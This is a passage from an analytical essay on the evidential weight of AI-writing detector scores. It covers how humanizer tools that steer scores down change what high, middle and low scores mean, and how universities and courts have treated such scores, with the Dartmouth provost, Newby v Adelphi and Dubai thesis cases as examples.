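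Any method that uses only the record has to give both people the same score. Suppose the correct score is 80% for the first person and 0% for the second. A score of 80% is right for the first but off by 80 points for the second. A score of 40% is off by 40 points for both, and any other score is off by more than that for one of them. In general, the worst-case error is at least half the difference between the highest and lowest contributions that fit the record. A better language model cannot reduce this error, because it can estimate which history is more common but not determine which one occurred. Drafts, revision histories and authenticated logs can reduce it by ruling out some of the histories.

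An AI detector works from the finished text without the prompt, so it faces the same limit whenever either a person or a model could have written the text. This is a worst-case limit. Amin and colleagues note that detection still works where human and AI writing differ, and that estimates of contribution can be accurate on average if people's ways of working are stable and well known.

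## What steering does to the weight of high, middle and low scores

Zheng draws two different conclusions from RateAudit. In discussing the results, Zheng writes that if software can reliably shift scores to arbitrary targets, the resulting verdicts "carry no diagnostic weight". At the end of the paper, Zheng argues only against treating the scores as "the sole evidence in consequential decisions".

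If scores had no diagnostic weight, every score would have a likelihood ratio of 1. The weaker claim, that a score is not conclusive by itself, is compatible with a very good detector. As Schnell points out, a high likelihood ratio can be powerful evidence without establishing certainty. A university could reasonably refuse to expel anyone on that evidence alone.

RateAudit supports the weaker claim. It shows that software can lower an AI document's score, but the weight of a score depends on how many AI users do this and on how often human texts score high. None of the human texts in Zheng's test on short passages scored 30% or more. But Zheng had already discarded human passages that scored 10% or more on the same detector, so the test cannot show how often the detector flags honest writers. Zheng wants companies to publish audited error rates before anyone uses their detectors for serious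 decisions, which would be pointless if the scores carried no weight.

### A worked example with disguised texts

Imagine a detector that flags 1% of human essays and 95% of AI essays. A university runs it on 10,000 essays, of which 1,000 are AI-written, a base rate of 10%. Some AI users disguise their essays so well that the detector flags none of the disguised ones:

| AI essays disguised | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Chance that a flagged essay is AI-written | Chance that an unflagged essay is AI-written |
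|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 90 | 95 | 91% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 570 | 90 | 57 | 86% | 4.6% |
| 90% | 95 | 90 | 9.5 | 51% | 9.2% |

A flag loses little of its weight as evidence when 40% of AI users escape detection, because AI essays are still 57 times as likely as human ones to be flagged. A flag would become worthless only if about 99% of AI essays were disguised, since the detector would then flag AI and human essays equally often.

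As more AI essays are disguised to lower their scores, a low score loses its value as evidence of innocence long before a high score loses its value as evidence of AI use. Without disguise, a human essay is about 20 times as likely as an AI essay to go unflagged. If 40% of AI essays are disguised, it is only 2.3 times as likely, and if 90% are, 1.1 times. At 90%, an unflagged essay has a 9.2% chance of being AI-written, barely below the 10% base rate.

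### When finding nothing is evidence

Forensic scientists face the same problem when they search for a trace and find none. In *When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of absence?*, Thompson and Scurich (2018) warn against dismissing such results with the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. According to a summary from Temple Law School, failing to find something is evidence that it was absent to the extent that the probability of detection exceeds the probability of a false positive. In the worked example, the probability of detection falls from 95% to 57% and then to 9.5%, while the probability of a false positive stays at 1%.

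Taroni, Bozza and colleagues (2019), in *More on the question 'When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of absence?'*, discuss a man accused of attacking a woman who spat on her attacker's T-shirt. If police arrest him 20 minutes later in the same shirt and find none of her DNA on it, the result supports his denial. If he changed his shirt straight after the attack, the clean shirt is uninformative. An unflagged essay is like the clean shirt, but the instructor usually doesn't know whether the student steered the score down.

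People can find negative results hard to weigh. *Evaluating Negative Forensic Evidence* found that juries of undergraduates were, sensibly, less likely to convict a defendant with no gunshot residue when they were told that a test would probably have found any. But the Temple summary describes mock jurors who gave little or no weight to a negative result when the chance of detection was 50%. An instructor who reasoned that way would ignore the lack of a flag in the 40% case, which would be a mistake because it still roughly halves the chance of AI use.

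*Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) offers a loose parallel from economic theory. It studies an employer who tests a worker on probation, knowing that a bad worker can pay to imitate a good one. The employer almost always chooses a test that can produce only failures or only passes. Under a failures-only test, each day without a failure improves the employer's opinion of the worker, but never enough to justify hiring. Similarly, when people can evade a detector, a student needs other evidence, such as drafts, to be cleared. The parallel is imperfect because good workers in the main model never fail, while detectors do flag honest students.

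### How many AI texts escape

The share of AI essays that escape detection is the share of AI users who try to disguise their work multiplied by how often the disguise succeeds. Estimates of the success rate vary widely. If every AI user used a tool as effective as the humanizer that Karr and colleagues tested, which evaded Pangram and GPTZero at least 96% of the time, a flagged essay in the worked example would have at most a 31% chance of being AI-written.

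*Humanized but Still True?* (2026) reports that 73% to 75% of an open model's rewrites scored below a threshold set for 5% false positives, averaged over four detectors. Even if everyone used a rewriting method that avoided detection 75% of the time, a flag in the worked example would still mean a 73% chance of AI authorship. The 73–75% figure overstates how much the rewriting helped. One of the detectors, RoBERTa, caught only 4% of the AI drafts before rewriting and 20% afterwards, so most of its misses were not caused by rewriting.

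Attempts to disguise AI text can also fail, or even make it easier to detect. *DAMAGE* (2025) describes a detector trained on humanized text that caught such text with few false positives, even when its developers trained a rewriting model to defeat it. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), light paraphrasing by a small language model made ChatGPT's answers easier to detect, or at least no harder, for every detector tested.

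It is harder to measure how many people try to avoid detection, but the master's admissions data set a limit for one population. GPTZero flagged 56% of applicants at least once in 2025. If nearly all those flags were correct, at most 44% of applicants could have used AI without being flagged, so most AI users in that pool were flagged at least once. Applicants who knew that the programme used a detector might have tried harder to avoid it.

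Stakes affect the answer too. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model people who change their data because a decision depends on it:

observed score = natural score + (weight of the score in the decision × gaming ability)

If everyone had the same gaming ability, the decision-maker could subtract the same amount from every score and lose no information. Because people differ in that ability, a good score may reflect either a good natural score or a talent for gaming. Giving scores more weight in the decision makes them less informative, though not worthless. When the two traits vary equally and independently, the natural score accounts for 80% of the variation in observed scores if the decision weight is 0.5, but only 50% if the weight is 1.

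Frankel and Kartik conclude that a decision-maker gets more accurate results by committing in advance to underuse the data. In one of their examples, the decision-maker sticks to a weight of 0.6 even though the resulting data would justify 0.75, because a higher weight would encourage more gaming.

### What would ruin a high score

Everything so far assumes that only AI users steer and that the 1% false-positive rate is right. If something raises the scores of human text instead, the asymmetry reverses. Suppose nobody disguises AI essays, but 10% of human essays are changed in a way that makes the detector flag them. The detector now flags 10.9% of human essays, the likelihood ratio of a flag drops from 95 to 8.7, and a flagged essay has a 49% chance of being AI-written. Changing a tenth of the human essays weakens a flag as evidence slightly more than disguising nine-tenths of the AI ones,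 because the original false-positive rate was only 1%. An unflagged essay still has only a 0.6% chance of being AI-written.

Scores can shift without anyone maliciously altering a student's file. Shill and Nandi point out that human text routinely goes through grammar correction and formatting changes, and can pick up invisible characters. They found that false accusations were concentrated in short texts, and that text length and the choice of AI model affected detectors' results more than any of their deliberate alterations did.

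Honest writing could also drift towards AI prose as people read more of it or learn from AI corrections. *Style as a Confound* (2026) reports that several detectors gave higher AI scores to academic texts written after language models became common, and that RoBERTa's false-positive rate rose from 92.7% to 96.4%. This is weak evidence of drift, because some of the later authors may have used AI, and a detector that already flagged 92.7% of human texts is poorly suited to measuring a change in style. But even a small drift could matter. If the false-positive rate in the worked example rose from 1% to 3%, a flag would mean a 78% chance of AI authorship instead of 91%.

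A poorly measured false-positive rate can do similar harm even if people don't change how they write. A threshold set on only 100 human texts to give a 1% rate could actually give 3.7%. At that rate, a flagged text has a 74% chance of being AI-written if nobody disguises their text, and a 22% chance if 90% of AI users do. A very low, well-measured rate has the opposite effect. Rajendhran and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 10,000 web pages from 2019 and it flagged none, so its true rate on such pages is probably below 0.03%, though student essays would need their own test. A detector with a rate that low could miss more than 90% of AI texts, and about 97% of its flags would still be correct at a 10% base rate.

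Zheng's stronger claim could therefore be true in some places. Zheng puts the false-positive rates of mainstream detectors at 5% to 12%, without naming a study. If those rates held and 90% of AI essays were disguised, a flag would have a likelihood ratio between 1.9 and 0.8 and so carry almost no weight. RateAudit measured neither the false-positive rate nor how often AI essays are disguised.

### Middle scores and scores just under a limit

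A middle score is the hardest to interpret because its meaning depends on where evaders stop. Suppose the university in the worked example divides unflagged essays into a middle band, just under the threshold, and a low band. The first two columns below are invented starting points, and the last two show what happens when 40% of AI users disguise their essays with different aims:

| Score | Human essays | AI essays, no disguise | AI essays, 40% steered to just under the limit | AI essays, 40% steered to near zero |
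|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1% | 95% | 57% | 57% |
| Middle | 4% | 4% | 42.4% | 2.4% |
| Low | 95% | 1% | 0.6% | 40.6% |

If no one disguises AI text, a middle score is uninformative. If evaders lower their scores to just under the limit, the same score has a likelihood ratio of 10.6, which is evidence of AI use. If they aim near zero, the ratio is 0.6, which is slight evidence in the student's favour. An instructor who doesn't know what evaders are doing can't tell which ratio applies.

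Evaders who know the limit have a reason to stop just below it. RateAudit took more computing time to reach lower targets, and Zheng's raters found that stronger rewriting preserved less of the content. Someone facing a 20% limit gains nothing by lowering the score to 5%. If all evaders reasoned this way, a score well below the limit would remain good evidence of innocence, while a score of 19% would be suspicious.

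People trying to evade detection cannot always choose the score their text gets. In *Detecting the Machine*, heavy rewriting tended to move the scores of AI answers to around 50% instead of into the range typical of human text.

Honest students can also end up just under a limit. To Vima's *Students are humanizing their writing by putting it through AI* quotes a 16-year-old who decided to check his own essays with a detector before submitting them, after a friend had to clear himself by showing a teacher his document history. If a fifth of human-written essays landed in the middle band because students had revised them to pass, the likelihood ratio of 10.6 would drop to about 2. Unusually many scores of 18% or 19% in one class would suggest that students were watching the score, but wouldn't show which of them had used AI.

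### Who is left among the flagged

As more AI users learn to evade detection, fewer of them are flagged, but the number of honest students flagged stays the same. In the worked example, 90 honest students are flagged in every row. They make up 9% of the flagged group when nobody disguises AI text and 49% when 90% of AI users disguise it. The table does not show which AI users are still flagged, but they are likely to be those who did not know about humanizers, could not afford a good one, or saw no reason to hide what they had done.

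Students who thought their use of AI was allowed belong to that last group. Suppose 500 of the 9,000 honest students had a model polish their drafts, which the rules permitted, and the detector flags 64% of these essays, as Pangram did with the older abstracts that Karr and colleagues had a model rewrite. It also flags 1% of the other 8,500 human essays. That makes about 407 flagged students who broke no rule:

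| AI essays disguised | Flagged students who broke the rules | Flagged students who did not | Share who broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 407 | 70% |
| 40% | 570 | 407 | 58% |
| 90% | 95 | 407 | 19% |

In the last row, four out of five flagged students are innocent, and most of those were flagged because they openly used a permitted tool. The 64% rate may be too high for lighter editing, but the direction of the effect does not depend on the exact figure.

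Correct flags also create unfairness, which a lower false-positive rate would not fix. A student who pasted in a chatbot's answer broke the rule, and it is no defence that classmates got away with it. But if 905 of 1,000 AI users go unflagged, as in the 90% case, who gets punished depends largely on skill and money. Punishment may even fall most heavily on the less serious offenders, since someone who pays to disguise an essay has planned the deception more carefully than someone who pastes in a paragraph the night before a deadline.

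Tools used to evade detectors can also alter facts. *Humanized but Still True?* found that the two tools worst at evasion did so in 55% and 45% of documents. An instructor who checks an essay's claims against its sources may therefore catch some students whom the detector misses, though people often get facts wrong too.

### Fingerprints and polygraphs

Courts use other evidence that people can fake or avoid. A burglar can wear gloves, so missing fingerprints do little to rule out a careful burglar, but a matching print is still strong evidence. Police can also plant prints. Wertheim (1994), in *Detection of Forged and Fabricated Latent Prints*, estimates that there were hundreds or even thousands of forged-print cases in the twentieth century, against millions of honest identifications. Fingerprints remained useful evidence because forgery was rare.

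Forging a fingerprint usually requires access to the evidence, and it can leave signs. Judge Midey (2007), in *Kinge v State of New York*, describes how a police investigator falsely claimed to have found Shirley Kinge's fingerprints on a gas can at a murder scene. Kinge was sentenced to 18 to 44 years, and a court threw out her conviction after the fabrication came to light. The investigator had not photographed the prints before lifting them or marked where on the can they came from, and he had wiped the can. A supervisor who enforced the handling rules might have stopped the fraud. No such rules protect an essay, which the student controls until submission, and RateAudit took only two to five minutes to steer a long document's score.

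Independent checking also works better for fingerprints than for AI detection. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), 156 examiners wrongly matched prints from different people in 0.2% of such comparisons, and no second examiner repeated any of those false matches. Examiners wrongly excluded a true match in 4.2% of comparisons, and other examiners repeated 15% of those errors. A second detector offers less protection because it may share the first detector's errors. A fingerprint match also points to a particular person, whereas a detector can at most point to a kind of source.

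The polygraph is a closer comparison, because the person being tested produces the signal and can try to control it. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) warns that such countermeasures could seriously undermine security screening. In its example, 10 of 10,000 employees are spies. With a strict threshold, 41 people fail, only 2 of them spies, and the other 8 spies pass. The council warned of a false sense of security and advised agencies that screen with the polygraph to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further.

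The polygraph numbers do not apply directly to essays, because spies are so rare. The strict polygraph test has a likelihood ratio of about 51, close to the 57 for a flag when 40% of AI essays are disguised. An employee who fails the polygraph has only a 5% chance of being a spy, but if 10% of essays were AI-written, the same ratio would mean an 85% chance that a flagged essay was one of them. The council also noted that no more accurate follow-up test existed for people who failed the polygraph, whereas an instructor can ask a flagged student for drafts or for an explanation of the argument.

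## How universities and courts have treated the percentages

At some Chinese universities, a detector's percentage alone can delay a student's graduation. These universities check theses for plagiarism and for their "AI rate", which is a document score. If the AI rate is over the limit, the university can bar the student from defending the thesis even if it passed the plagiarism check, according to Guangming Online's *As Chinese universities use AI detectors to screen theses, questions arise* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua.

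### Limits on the "AI rate"

The limits vary widely. Tianjin University of Science and Technology set a maximum of 40% for undergraduate theses in 2024 and kept it for 2025 graduates, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025). Huazhong University of Science and Technology has a cap of 20%, according to China Daily, so a thesis scoring 30% would exceed its limit but not Tianjin's.

Mezha's *Chinese students use AI tools to outsmart AI detectors*, which retells a 2025 investigation by the magazine Rest of World, puts the limits on AI-detection scores at 15% to 40% and lists delayed graduation and expulsion among the possible penalties. Fudan University in Shanghai instead banned particular uses of AI, including research design, data collection and thesis writing. Serious violations can lead to a failing grade or affect a student's eligibility for a degree.

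A 40% limit makes sense only if the percentage measures how much of the work AI did. A Tianjin official told state television that the policy lets students use AI for basic assistance while doing the core academic work themselves. But detectors respond to wording, so a student could exceed 40% by having a chatbot polish original research, or stay under it by taking the whole argument from a chatbot and rewriting it by hand.

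East China Normal University's first rule was more precise, capping "directly generated" content at 20% and excluding text that students had revised and adapted to their own research. A detector that analyzes only the finished thesis cannot apply this rule, because that would require the version of each passage from before the student revised it.

Zhang Linghan, who heads an institute of AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, told Xinhua that universities like percentage limits because they are easy to administer and can deter cheating. But she said the limits lack strong scientific support and a percentage alone "cannot serve as reliable evidence of academic misconduct". All four scholars Xinhua interviewed opposed using the percentage as the decisive standard.

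Some detection platforms have given scores of more than 80% to passages by Lu Xun and Zhu Ziqing, two writers who died before 1950. Wang Feng, a dean at East China Normal University, explains that the stylistic conventions detectors associate with AI come largely from classic literature. Another likely reason is that these famous passages appear many times in language models' training data, which makes almost every word predictable. The scores are certainly wrong, but they do not show how often the same platforms wrongly flag a new student thesis.

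Wang also said that results differ between platforms, and that one platform can give the same paper different results at different times. Whether a paper near the limit passes therefore depends partly on chance. Suppose a thesis scores below the limit on 30% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. A student who can submit it only once has a 30% chance of passing, while a student who can submit it five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one passing report (1 − 0.7⁵) without changing a word.

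### When the limit becomes the target

Once a university publishes a limit, students can work on the score instead of the thesis. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less useful once people have a reason to hit a particular value. If the limit is 20% and a draft scores 25%, the student needs to lower the score by five points and meets the limit whether the drop comes from better research or clumsier sentences.

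Sixth Tone's *For Chinese Students, the New Tactic Against AI Checks* describes a student, Wen Suyu, who feared her dissertation would be flagged as AI-written even though she had written most of its nearly 30,000 characters herself. Eight hours of editing lowered its score from 17% to 14%. She then paid 360 yuan (about $50) to PaperPass, a service that promised to lower it further. Yicai Global's *Universities’ AI Detection Thresholds Draw Student Complaints Over False Positives* reports that a postgraduate spent 780 yuan on repeated revisions and retests before the score fell below the limit. The student said the software had flagged detailed descriptions of experiments that were entirely original. Another student told Xinhua that a thesis still scored 30% after five rounds of revision.

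These are the students' own accounts, and nobody has checked who wrote the flagged passages. But they show that paying to lower a score is an ordinary expense for some people who say they did the work themselves. In RateAudit, software lowered the scores of machine-written documents, whereas Wen paid PaperPass to lower the score of a dissertation she says she mostly wrote herself.

Universities mostly rely on detectors from China National Knowledge Infrastructure, Wanfang Data and Chongqing VIP, according to the Rest of World investigation, which the Indian news site Scroll republished. Chongqing VIP and PaperPass sell both AI detection and services that help students lower their scores. A company that sells both earns more when students fear a high score, though this does not prove that either company inflates its scores. Such a company can also test its rewriting against its own detector,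 and having a detector to test against made steering the scores easier for Zheng.

When students deliberately lower their scores, a policy can look more effective than it is. Suppose 200 of 1,000 draft theses score above a 20% limit, and language models wrote 150 of those 200. If all 200 students pay to bring their scores down to 19%, the university will see no thesis over the limit and could conclude that the rule had ended AI writing. But 150 machine-written theses would remain, and 50 honest students would have paid to make their own writing worse. Zhang describes both a grey market in score reduction and "meaningless rewriting" by students.

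### Where teachers start to investigate

Elsewhere, the choice of a threshold often falls to individual teachers. GPTZero asked over a hundred educators in its user community what score would make them investigate further, and Barlow published the answers on the company's site:

| Score that would prompt an investigation | Share of educators | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
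| 21–40% | 31.6% | 47.9% |
| 41–60% | 23.1% | 70.9% |
| 61–80% | 15.4% | 86.3% |
| 81–100% | 9.4% | 95.7% |
| None of these | 4.3% | 100% |

The percentages are consistent with a sample of 117 people. A company that sells a detector surveyed its own users, so the figures are probably a poor guide to teachers who avoid detectors. Even within this group, about half of the teachers would investigate a student with a score of 45%, while a quarter would not.

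Barlow quotes comments that suggest some teachers misread the scores they act on. One grader would ask for a rewrite of an essay scoring 53% "because it's more than 50% AI generated", although a GPTZero percentage is closer to a probability than to a share of the text. Another evaluator reasons that nobody would submit a paper copied whole from ChatGPT, and so distrusts scores of 100%, which are generally the strongest evidence of AI authorship.

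Barlow also mentions university policies that impose penalties or an automatic fail for any score over 15%. A university using Turnitin could not apply such a rule to scores of 16% to 19%, because Turnitin replaces them with an asterisk. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* quotes more cautious researchers, who would treat a score, especially one above 60%, as "one key indicator" alongside university policy and what the student discloses. Seven in ten of the surveyed teachers would have started investigating by the time a score reached 60%.

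Starting an investigation at a low score does little harm if the investigation consists of looking at drafts and talking to the student, but much more if the student has to disprove the score. Turnitin's advice to treat its result as a single data point fits only the first kind of investigation.

### Universities that switched detectors off

Some universities have stopped using detectors. Chopra (2026), in *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors*, reports that American universities are turning away from them even though chatbots have made large-scale cheating easier. In Australia, Curtin University disabled Turnitin's AI detection in January 2026. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) quotes Yale's teaching centre as saying that it "doesn't endorse the use of AI detection software". It also describes an internal memo from Washington State University, which cancelled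 its detection contract in February.

The Washington State memo estimates that the detector wrongly flagged almost 1,500 assignments in one term, based on a 1% false-positive rate applied to all of the nearly 150,000 assignments it checked. That rate applies only to human-written work, so if AI had written a tenth of the assignments, the estimate would fall to about 1,350. Vanderbilt University made a similar calculation when it disabled Turnitin's detector in 2023, estimating that the tool could have mislabelled 750 of 75,000 papers. Both estimates assume that the 1% rate was right for the university's own students.

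The memo also reports that between 2023 and 2025, a third of the AI cases that reached Washington State's hearing boards ended with a finding of "not responsible" because the detector was the only evidence. Some of those students may have used AI, but the boards decided that a flag by itself did not prove it. The university was therefore bringing accusations that its own procedures would not uphold.

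A committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) looked at undergraduate assignments, and AI can complete almost all the written ones, according to Spitalniak (2026) in *AI can complete 'almost' all written assignments for MIT undergrads, report says*. The committee wants faculty to be able to update their courses without "multi-committee, year-long review processes". Even a perfect detector would not fully solve this problem, because a student could study a model's answer and then write the essay unaided.

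### The provost who wrote about detection

Santiago Schnell, whose essay explains why a percentage cannot prove authorship, was provost (chief academic officer) of Dartmouth College when detectors flagged his own writing. The essay lists only a University of Michigan affiliation, but ABC News' *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the provost as a mathematical biologist who had worked at Michigan. The name, field and former employer match, so they are almost certainly the same person.

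On August 26, 2026, Semafor reported that Pangram had flagged a column by Schnell in *The Washington Post* about AI cheating at universities. The student newspaper, *The Dartmouth*, then ran more of his work through Pangram and reported a median score of 96% for his 2026 publications in *Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as ‘AI-written’* (2026).

Later reports changed the meaning of these numbers. Palmer (2026), in *Dartmouth Provost Resigns Over AI Use*, describes the student newspaper's result as 96% AI-written "across the nine professional articles", but the 96% was a median. At least five of the nine articles therefore scored 96% or more, and the average could in principle be anywhere from 53% to 98%. Palmer also gives the *Post* column's score as at least 80%, while the student newspaper gives it as 100%.

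The scores were still strong evidence that a model had shaped the wording. The student newspaper also ran Pangram on Schnell's writing from before ChatGPT's release, and it classified that writing as human. Schnell is therefore unlikely to have a style that Pangram mistakes for AI. Instructors can seldom make this comparison for a first-year student.

Schnell said he had used ChatGPT to "refine a few arguments" in the column, but that the column was based on his "own thinking" and AI was not a substitute for his "intellectual judgment or authorship". The student newspaper ran his emailed statement through a detector, which also flagged it. He replied that he had written a draft of the email and used AI for language and clarity. A Pangram score cannot refute this account, because Pangram flagged most of the human-written abstracts that a model had rewritten in the study by Karr and colleagues.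 Nor could the score show whose arguments the column made, or whether a publisher's rules required him to disclose the help.

Dartmouth's president appointed a committee to investigate Provost Santiago Schnell's use of AI, and it did not use a detector. Dartmouth College's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026) relies on logs from the college's Claude account, emails and publishers' policies. The logs show that Schnell asked Claude to correct the manuscript files for a paper on chemical kinetics, revise a figure and check a response that ChatGPT had written. The publisher required authors to disclose such use, but Schnell had not disclosed it.

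Schnell said he had relied on author instructions from before 2025 and that disclosure "would have been the best approach". The committee found that the publisher had required disclosure since at least 2023. In October Schnell told the journal he had used ChatGPT but did not mention Claude. The committee concluded that he had broken the *Post*'s disclosure policy and "was not forthcoming" about his AI use.

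The logs provided information that a percentage could not, but they were incomplete because Schnell handed over his college laptop but not the logs of his personal AI accounts. The committee also limited itself to writings where it could readily establish both AI use and a possible breach, so its findings do not show how much of his other work involved AI. It was not running a disciplinary hearing and recommended no penalty. Schnell resigned on October 28, which Dartmouth College's *An Update on the Provost Review* (2026) calls "his decision". Palmer notes that a faculty no-confidence vote was less than two weeks away.

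Schnell discloses his use of AI in his essay on detection but declares no relevant financial or non-financial interests, although he began the essay after Semafor had published its report. Readers have reason to know about his personal stake in the subject, but it does not affect the mathematics, which is standard and anyone can check.

### Newby v Adelphi University

The most detailed court ruling on a detector score is *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, in which Marber (2026) annulled Adelphi University's finding that Orion Newby, a first-year student, had used AI to write a history essay. Marber sits on the Supreme Court of Nassau County, New York, which is a trial-level court despite its name, so the decision does not bind other judges.

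Newby has autism and was in a university academic support programme. A tutor from the programme helped him with the essay, which he submitted in November 2024. His professor gave it a zero and reported him for using generative AI, citing a Turnitin score of 100%. According to the professor, Newby said he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant, but that AI had not written the essay. Newby denied using AI and submitted results from two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, which his parents had run. Both gave a 0% chance of AI writing.

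The university's academic integrity officer found Newby responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The professor then emailed Newby that he had expected the officer's team to make its own decision, but the system seemed to treat a student as responsible by default. He advised Newby to reply that the essay "was not written with Al" (the opinion's spelling) and ask the office to reconsider. Newby appealed, and the same officer rejected the appeal two days later.

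Marber did not have to decide whether Newby had used AI, because New York courts give private universities broad discretion over discipline. The courts ask only whether a university acted arbitrarily, meaning without a sound basis in reason or the facts, and whether it substantially followed its own rules. A ruling for or against a university therefore does not establish who wrote the essay.

Adelphi lost on both questions. Marber held that the professor's email, "at a minimum", undermined the accusation, which left the finding without a valid basis. The university had also broken its own rules by not letting Newby consult an adviser of his choice. The rules required a meaningful hearing and a decision based on most of the relevant information, but the officer had not considered the two results of 0%. An appeal to the person who made the original decision was also not meaningful.

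The ruling does not address Turnitin's accuracy, cite an error rate, or hold that a university may never rely on a detector. Marber mentions the tutor's help when describing the facts but does not use it in the reasoning. Most of the objections would apply even if the detector were perfect, since Newby would still have had no adviser and no independent appeal. A university that avoided these mistakes could defend a finding based on a detector score without contradicting the decision.

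The email is a weaker retraction than one might infer from the result. In the email, which Newby's lawyers called a "disavowal", the professor criticised the process and suggested what Newby should say, but he did not write that he had been mistaken about the essay. Marber only had to read it as undermining a case that rested entirely on the professor's report, not as a full retraction.

Probability theory supports Marber's point about the conflicting detectors. Suppose that 10% of essays are AI-written and that a Turnitin score of 100% is 100 times as likely for an AI essay as for a human one. That score alone would mean a 92% chance of AI authorship. Suppose also that each of the other two detectors returns a score of 0% for 90% of human essays and 30% of AI essays. A score of 0% is then one-third as likely for an AI essay as for a human one. If the two detectors' errors are independent,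 their 0% scores reduce the chance of AI authorship from 92% to 55%.

The reduction would be smaller with less reliable detectors, or with two that make the same mistakes. The officer could reasonably have given the two results little weight after examining them, but Marber objected that the officer had not considered them at all.

The court ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record and cancelled the penalty. Newby had also requested repayment of his tuition fees, which the court did not order.

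### A Dubai thesis with invented rulings

A student in Dubai challenged the reliability of AI detectors in court and lost. Ali reports in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme* that a university dismissed him over a thesis on international dispute resolution law. An investigator had concluded in February 2024 that he had used AI to generate parts of the thesis and had copied material without proper acknowledgement. He sued for reinstatement and 100,000 dirhams in compensation, arguing that detection software could not provide conclusive evidence of misconduct.

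The Court of Cassation rejected the student's final appeal on October 29, 2026. It held that doubts about detectors did not invalidate the other evidence. An expert appointed by the Court of Appeal had found fabricated or inaccurate legal references in the thesis, including judicial rulings that did not exist. He objected that the expert should not have examined the thesis's content, but the court ruled that checking the references was relevant to whether the work was honest.

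Invented rulings are better evidence than a score because anyone with access to the court records can check them. Rewriting software might lower the thesis's AI percentage, but the cited cases would still not exist. Inventing rulings is also misconduct no matter who or what invented them, so the court did not have to establish that a model wrote the thesis. Chu Zhaohui, an education researcher interviewed by Xinhua, found the same kind of evidence in a student assignment that cited an article Chu had never written, with a journal name and page numbers.

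Marber considered whether Adelphi had reached its decision properly, while the Dubai courts relied on an expert who examined the thesis after the university had dismissed the student. Under Marber's approach, later proof of misconduct would not necessarily validate a decision that the university had reached unfairly. The rulings are compatible because the courts addressed different questions. Neither ruling determines how much weight a detector score should carry when it is the main evidence and the university has followed its own rules.

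### Complaints outside the courts

Most disputes end inside the university or with an ombudsman. In *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused*, Wallace (2026) reports that a University of Houston-Downtown student who received an F after an accusation of AI use won an appeal. The Young Reporter's *AI detection tools spark false plagiarism fears among university students* describes a nursing student in Hong Kong who failed a course in 2025 after a detector flagged his project. He insisted that the work was his own, but he lost his appeal and had to retake the course.

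Students in England can take unresolved complaints to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). *Catching the wrong students* (2026), from the British higher education think tank HEPI, reports that the OIA published four case summaries about alleged AI misconduct in July 2025. The OIA found wholly or partly against the university in three of the cases, and three involved international or second-language students.

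HEPI calls these cases "the predictable consequence of deploying unreliable tools" against a group that the tools unfairly disadvantage. Four published summaries are too few to support this, and an ombudsman may uphold a complaint over poor procedure without finding the student innocent. HEPI also relies on the 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, whose results do not describe current products. The summaries are better evidence that universities mishandled some accusations than that detectors caused a particular number of false ones.

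A student whom the University of Michigan put on probation for unauthorised AI use sued university officials and instructors in February 2026, Reason reports. She says she has an anxiety disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and that people could mistake writing traits related to her disabilities for signs of AI. Her claims rest on disability law and her right to a fair procedure. The court has not yet ruled on the evidence. In July it decided only that she could not sue under a pseudonym.

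### Who appeals

Disputes that become public are an unrepresentative sample of the cases in which a university uses a detector. Suppose a university accuses 1,000 students, of whom 950 used AI and 50 did not. If 40 of the innocent students and 20 of the others appeal, two-thirds of the appeals will come from innocent students, although 95% of the accusations were correct. If one student in ten appeals from each group, only 5% will. The accusations are the same in both examples, so the share of appeals that succeed cannot show how often a detector is wrong.

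Students who appeal also lose time, money and privacy. Newby's only formal sanction was a workshop, but clearing his record took 14 months and a lawsuit. The Dubai case lasted almost three years from accusation to final ruling, and the student had to pay legal costs. The Michigan student must identify herself in a public case about alleged cheating and her mental health. Some innocent students will accept a light penalty rather than appeal, and their cases are unlikely to appear in the news.

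AI users who get their scores below the limit do not appear in case reports, because nobody accuses them. Even a judgment may not establish who or what wrote the text. Marber cleared Newby's record without finding that Newby had written the essay unaided, so a researcher could not count Turnitin's 100% as a false positive or a correct detection.

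## Whether scores should be excluded, corroborated or allowed under an error cap

Even with fair procedures, a university must decide how much a detector score may count in a serious decision, such as failing or expelling a student. It could exclude the score. It could require corroboration, so that a score may prompt an inquiry but a finding of misconduct needs independent evidence. Or it could set an error cap, allowing the score to count towards a finding if the detector has met a stated false-positive limit on comparable texts.

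The rules lead to different results when a long essay scores 100%, when a thesis scores 30% at a university with a 20% limit, and when an accused student offers a score of 0% in defence.

### Exclusion

The best argument for exclusion is that a score can bias how a panel judges all later evidence. An instructor who has seen "100% AI-generated" may take a hesitant interview answer as a sign of guilt and a fluent one as a sign of rehearsal, so the interview is no longer an independent check on the score. The accused student also has no way to examine the score, whereas a plagiarism report names the source so that anyone can compare the two passages.

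The strongest objection to exclusion is that it discards evidence that can be very good and leaves instructors to rely on hunches. Hunches also produce false positives, at a rate nobody has measured, and may do so most often for the same students whose prose sounds formulaic. A university can also keep the score but limit its influence by withholding it from the people who question the student and read the drafts, although the student still can't examine the score.

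### Detectors that list their reasons

A different kind of detector might help with that. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe one that can list the features of a text behind its score. A sparse autoencoder is a network that translates a language model's internal activity into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The team used these features as follows:

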